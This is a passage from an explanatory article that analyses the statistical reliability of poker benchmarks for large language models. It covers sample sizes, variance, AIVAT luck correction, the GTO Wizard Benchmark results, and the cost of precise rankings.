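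and a standard deviation of 1.5s. Pluribus's raw results at a six-player table had a standard deviation of 8.8 big blinds per hand. With that value, the standard error of the gap is 21 bb/100, about five times the gap itself. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 bb/100 would take about 850,000 hands, more than 220 times as many as the models played.

The evidence that o3 was better than an average player at the table is stronger, but it depends on s. If s was 8.8, the luckiest of nine equal players would finish about $17,000 ahead on average, and o3 won more than twice that. But TechRadar describes most of the models as too aggressive, which makes pots larger and so raises s. If s was 13, one of nine equal players would win as much as o3 did in about one contest in ten.

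Meta's Llama 4 lost its whole $100,000, slightly more than the top three models' combined profit of $99,128. The totals don't show who won Llama's chips, but the ranking may mostly reflect which models took the most from one very weak player. The 2008 computer poker competition had the same problem with Ballarat.

### Vals AI: ten seats and a skill rating

In December 2025, Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) reported a larger contest, with 17 models and 20,000 hands at ten-player tables. Ten of the models first played 100 games of 100 hands each. The organisers used ten seeds, each fixing the shuffles for a whole game, and played each seed with ten random seatings. Different models therefore received the same cards, as in a duplicate match. But random seatings balance the cards only on average, and the 100 games contained only ten independent sets of shuffles.

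Each player started a game with 100 big blinds, kept its chips from hand to hand and could not buy more, so the sample size should be counted in games rather than hands. Vals AI rated the models with TrueSkill, a Microsoft system that estimates each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, and updates both from the finishing order of every game.

The finishing order ignores how much each player won. At a ten-player table, a player who always folds loses 1.5 big blinds every ten hands, a winning rate of −15 bb/100. After 100 hands it would still have about 85 of its 100 big blinds, or somewhat less if other players go broke and the blinds come round faster. It would finish ahead of everyone who lost more.

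GPT 5.2 came first in Vals AI's ratings with 1,131.8, and DeepSeek V3.2 had 1,090.3. If Vals AI kept TrueSkill's standard allowance for luck, a gap of 41.5 points means the higher-rated model finishes ahead in about 57% of games. Distinguishing 57% from an even chance takes about 400 games, but the models that joined later played as few as 50. Vals AI also notes that the winner in one seating went out early in another.

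### Matches of 1,000 hands

In *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026), six models played one another heads-up for 1,000 hands per pairing. The figures below are each model's totals over five matches.

| Model | Share of hands won | Winning rate (bb/100) | Times it went broke and bought in again |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54.3% | +143 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.9% | +90 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.6% | +87 | 43 |
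| Grok 4.1 | 61.2% | +40 | 46 |
| Mistral Large | 35.7% | −42 | 54 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 63.9% | −318 | 164 |

DeepSeek won the most hands and lost the most money, like the player in the earlier example who wins 80% of its hands. It leads every opponent in Ohanian's chart of the individual matches, but the chart shows only the share of hands won, not who won money from whom.

The number of rebuys gives a rough estimate of the variance. Ohanian's figures for return on investment imply that each rebuy was 100 big blinds. The players rebought 368 times in 15,000 hands, or once every 41 hands. If they usually lost the whole stack in one hand, these hands alone add about 245 (100²/41) to the variance, which gives a standard deviation of about 16 big blinds per hand.

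With that value, each winning rate in the table has a standard error of about 22 bb/100. DeepSeek's loss is far too large to be luck. GPT-5.2's lead of 54 bb/100 over Claude is only about 1.7 standard errors of the difference, and Claude and Gemini are too close to rank. Ohanian acknowledges that the sample is small and suggests 5,000 to 10,000 hands per match, but even 10,000 hands would leave a 95% interval of about ±31 bb/100.

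Kaggle, a Google platform for data science competitions, held a heads-up no-limit poker tournament in February 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced that the top eight models on Kaggle's poker leaderboard would play over three days, with semi-finals and a final. The announcement does not give the number of hands per match or the method of balancing seats, and refers readers to Kaggle's blog for its evaluation method.

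The number of hands matters a lot in a knockout tournament, because the winner of an eight-player event has to win three matches in a row. Suppose one model has an edge of 10 bb/100 over every opponent, with a standard deviation of 14 big blinds per hand. In matches of 1,000 hands, it would win each match about 59% of the time and the tournament about 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a model chosen at random. To win each match 90% of the time, it would need matches of about 32,000 hands, and it would still lose more than a quarter of tournaments.

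### Replaying deals, writing programs and answering questions

Some testers try to get more information from a limited number of hands. HoldemAgentBench's *Scoring Methodology* (2026) describes a score based on playing every deal from every position, with stacks reset each time. Softmax, which runs a contest for AI policies, plays each shuffled deck twice and rotates the table by half its seats. In heads-up play, this swaps the two players' cards. At a six-player table, each player gets the cards of only two of the six seats, so much of the luck remains. Softmax also calculates exact exploitability for Kuhn and Leduc poker, which none of the contests above did for any game.

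*Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, by Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, describes another approach, in which language models write poker programs that then play a six-player tournament. Claude 4 Sonnet came first. Playing many hands takes little computation because the programs don't need a reply from the model for each action, but the result also depends on the model's programming skill.

*PokerBench*, by Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, mostly tests models by comparing their choices in 11,000 situations with answers from a solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium play. This is faster than playing tens of thousands of hands after every change to a model. GPT-4 did best among the models without special training, with 53.55% correct. The sampling error is at most half a percentage point, because the luck of the cards doesn't affect the score.

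Such a score has a different weakness because it counts every error the same, whether the error loses a tenth of a big blind or a whole stack. The researchers also kept only situations where the solver chooses one action more than half the time, so the test gives little evidence of whether a model mixes its actions in the right proportions. Still, when they played versions of their own trained models against each other, the versions with higher scores won more.

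### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

A benchmark by GTO Wizard, which sells poker training software, tests every model against the same strong opponent, the company's near-equilibrium program. GTO stands for game-theory optimal, poker players' name for equilibrium play. In March 2026, Provost and colleagues reported 5,000 heads-up hands for each model. Both sides started every hand with 200 big blinds.

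The models received the hand history as text, with a prompt stating that their opponent was an equilibrium program. They had no calculator, solver or other tools. Four simple baseline players, such as one that always folds, also played. Because the program's action probabilities are known, Provost and colleagues could correct every result with AIVAT.

This correction greatly changes how small an edge can be detected from the hands. The table gives the smallest edge that each design had an 80% chance of detecting.

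| Result | Hands | Standard deviation per hand (big blinds) | Smallest detectable edge (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model at PokerBattle | 3,799 | 8.8 (assumed) | 40 |
| One of Ohanian's matches | 1,000 | 16 (rough estimate) | 142 |
| One model's total in Ohanian's contest | 5,000 | 16 (rough estimate) | 63 |
| GPT-5.3 in the GTO Wizard Benchmark | 5,000 | 2.1 after AIVAT | 8.5 |

The results of the benchmark, in bb/100, are below. Baseline players are in italics.

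| Player | Corrected score | Standard error | Uncorrected result | Cost of 5,000 hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 | −26 | $1,041 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 | +29 | $1,915 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 | 3.9 | −22 | $288 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | +21 | $323 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 | −12 | $142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | 3.9 | −45 | $177 |
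| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | −30 | $72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | 4.9 | −25 | $123 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 | −53 | $59 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 | −55 | – |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 | 7.7 | −86 | $612 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 | 7.6 | −59 | $34 |
| *Always folds* | −64.6 | 1.7 | −63 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −107.9 | 9.1 | −159 | $15 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | −173 | $403 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 | 15.3 | −190 | $3 |
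| *Always checks or calls* | −241.0 | 13.4 | −269 | – |
| *Acts at random* | −284.9 | 15.1 | −302 | – |
| *Always goes all in* | −380.6 | 2.2 | −332 | – |

After correction for luck, every model lost, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which finished ahead in chips. The best score, −16 bb/100, is a loss about three times as large as a strong professional's usual winning rate. It is still a large improvement on GPT-4, which lost 136 bb/100 and came out less than three years before GPT-5.3.

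### Which ranks the errors separate

Provost and colleagues describe the ± after each score in their main table as the standard deviation of the match, but its meaning varies by row. For most players it is 1.96 times the figure in their detailed table, which makes it a 95% interval. For five of the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 entries, it equals the detailed figure. The main table's ±8.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and ±3.7 for GPT-5.4 therefore wrongly suggest that GPT-5.4's score is more than twice as precise. The table above uses the detailed figures and treats all of them as standard errors.

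The mix-up affects one rank, because Provost and colleagues order the players by the lower end of the 95% interval. They place GPT-5.4 without reasoning above the player that always folds, but with the full multiplier GPT-5.4's interval would reach down to −71, below the folding player's −68.

The order of neighbouring models in the table is mostly unreliable. Of the 14 pairs of neighbouring language models, excluding baselines, only two differ by more than 1.96 standard errors (GPT-4o leads GPT-5.4 Mini, and GPT-4 leads GPT-5.4 Nano). First and fifth place are only about one standard error apart. Some models further apart in the table differ clearly. For example, GPT-5.3 with extra high reasoning leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by nearly four standard errors.

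A player that folds every hand is a useful baseline because it needs no skill. Nine models did significantly better than this player, three (GPT-5.4 without reasoning, Grok 4 and GPT-4o) did about as well, and the last three did worse. The folding player lost less than the 75 bb/100 mentioned earlier because the program sometimes folds first.

### What a more precise ranking would cost

The cost per hand ranges from 38 cents for GPT-5.4 with extra high reasoning to less than a tenth of a cent for GPT-5.4 Nano. The next table uses the detection formula to estimate the cost of detecting a professional-sized edge of 5 bb/100 for one model against the program.

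| Model | Cost per hand | Hands needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | $0.38 | 21,600 | $8,300 |
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | $0.21 | 14,500 | $3,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.065 | 30,200 | $2,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.014 | 8,300 | $120 |
| Grok 4 | $0.12 | 92,700 | $11,400 |

Grok 4 costs only a third as much per hand as GPT-5.4, but it is the most expensive model to test because its corrected results vary about twice as much, so it needs more hands.

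Comparing two similar models takes far more hands and money. Ranking the top two entries, which are 1.8 bb/100 apart, would take about 280,000 hands for each and cost about $165,000. At the benchmark's pace, GPT-5.4 would need four years to play its hands one at a time. Without AIVAT, detecting even the 5 bb/100 edge in the table would take GPT-5.4 about a million hands and cost nearly $400,000.

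### Value mistakes and frequency mistakes

Provost and colleagues call the two kinds of mistake described earlier value mistakes (actions that equilibrium play never uses) and frequency mistakes (the right actions with the wrong probabilities). To see the difference, suppose the pot on the river is 10 big blinds, and a player who holds either a certain winner or a certain loser can bet 10 or check. An equilibrium opponent calls half the time. Bluffing with the loser then wins 10 half the time and loses 10 half the time, which averages zero, the same as giving up. Betting with the winner earns 10 after a fold and 20 after a call, which averages 15.

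- A player who checks the winner earns 10 instead of 15. This is a value mistake, and the equilibrium opponent gains 5 big blinds from it.
- A player who bets the winner but never bluffs earns 15 and 0, exactly as much as an equilibrium player. This is a frequency mistake. An opponent who notices it can fold to every bet, which lowers the earnings of the winner to 10.

Provost and colleagues say their benchmark measures only value mistakes, because its program keeps the same strategy whatever the model does. In Kuhn poker, the equilibrium strategy N tied with A for the same reason. The score therefore does not indicate how much an adaptive opponent could win.

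An opponent that adapts to a model's play may be able to win a large amount from it. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 reraises from the big blind only with its very best cards and calls with almost everything else, so an observant opponent could fold whenever it reraises. They also found that the models mix their actions much less than the program does, and seem to consider the cards they hold but not the others they could hold in the same situation. The researchers plan to add an opponent that adapts.

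Local best response could test for these faults, but it needs the model's action probabilities for every holding, so the tester would have to ask the model about up to 1,326 holdings at each decision. If GPT-5.4 makes about three decisions per hand, each one costs about 13 cents, so asking about all 1,326 holdings at a single decision would cost about $170.

Some value mistakes come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 with extra high reasoning got the suits of its own cards wrong in about 2% of hands, for example by treating the queen of diamonds and nine of spades as suited. GPT-4 once described three fives on the board as five of a kind. Provost and colleagues think such errors explain part of the gap to the program. Misread suits can't explain much of GPT-5.3's loss of 16 bb/100, because at two errors per 100 hands, it would have to lose 8 big blinds on each one to account for the whole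 loss.

The program itself only approximates equilibrium play. Provost and colleagues say its exploitability is close to zero, but they give no measurement. Their evidence is that it beat Slumbot, but a program can win such matches and still have large weaknesses, as the competition programs did.

### PokerSkill: rules for the model to choose from

*PokerSkill* tests how much a language model gains from expert help. At each decision, ordinary code classifies the cards and the betting so far, picks the relevant advice from a library that poker experts wrote, and limits the choice to a few reasonable actions. The model then selects one. In April and May 2026, the researchers had three models play at least 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard's program. The scores are in mbb/hand.

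| Player | Generic prompt | With the rules | Gain | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 | 75 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 | 124 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 | 83 | 1.2 |
| Rules only, no language model | – | −132 ± 19 | – | – |

The meaning of ± is unclear here too, because the main results table labels it as one standard error while an appendix describes all intervals as 95%. The first reading fits better, since the ±44 for Claude Opus 4.6 is the standard error from Provost and colleagues' detailed table. On that reading, the gain for Opus 4.7 isn't significant.

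The ±64 for Opus 4.7 is also surprisingly wide. Over 5,000 hands it implies a standard deviation of 4.5 big blinds per hand, more than twice that of Opus 4.6 under the same rules. A few very large pots could cause this, as could a match shorter than 5,000 hands. If the two models' results varied equally, about 1,000 hands would give ±64.

A player that used only the rules, taking the first action on the list of reasonable ones, did as well as GPT-5.5 without the rules. GPT-5.5 with the rules did better than the rules alone by 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that the model adds something. The two Claude models led the rules alone by 1.5 standard errors or less.

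The standard errors are too large to support the paradox the researchers describe in the generic-prompt results, that newer models don't always do better. For instance, GPT-5.4 lost 46 mbb/hand more than GPT-5.5, but the standard error of that difference is 45.

### Tenfold or thirtyfold

Provost and colleagues say that AIVAT cuts the number of hands needed by a factor of ten in their benchmark. *PokerSkill* reports a factor of 30 against the same opponent. The benchmark's results suggest that both figures can be right, but for different players.

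The gap between a player's uncorrected and corrected results is the luck AIVAT removed. If that luck is uncorrelated with the remaining noise, the variance of the uncorrected result is the average squared gap plus the average squared standard error. The table shows this calculation for the language models in the benchmark, in (bb/100)².

| Models | Average squared gap | Average squared standard error | Reduction in variance |
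|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest (GPT-5.3 to Kimi K2.5) | 521 | 19 | 29 times |
| Six weakest | 778 | 109 | 8 times |

The estimate is rough because it comes from so few models, but the difference is consistent with the earlier Leduc test, where AIVAT also reduced the number of hands needed by much less when one player acted at random.

The AIVAT correction adds noise to the result of the player that always folds. This player can't win or lose more than one big blind in a hand, so its uncorrected result has a standard error of at most 1.1 bb/100, compared with 1.7 after the correction. AIVAT adjusts for good and bad cards as if the player would use them, but this player folds whatever it is dealt.

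### Scores on a changing leaderboard

*PokerSkill* also concludes that all three models, with the rules, play better than Slumbot, which lost 194 mbb/hand to GTO Wizard's program. It acknowledges that the comparison is indirect. The program played Slumbot in 2022 and may have changed since, and two players' losses to a common opponent don't settle which of them would win a match.

The models can change too, so a name such as GPT-5.5 doesn't necessarily refer to one fixed strategy. The researchers used the versions available in April and May 2026 and warn that later updates may alter the results. GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* (2026) at least identifies the opponent by listing the program's version next to each score. The company says no major language model has yet beaten the program.
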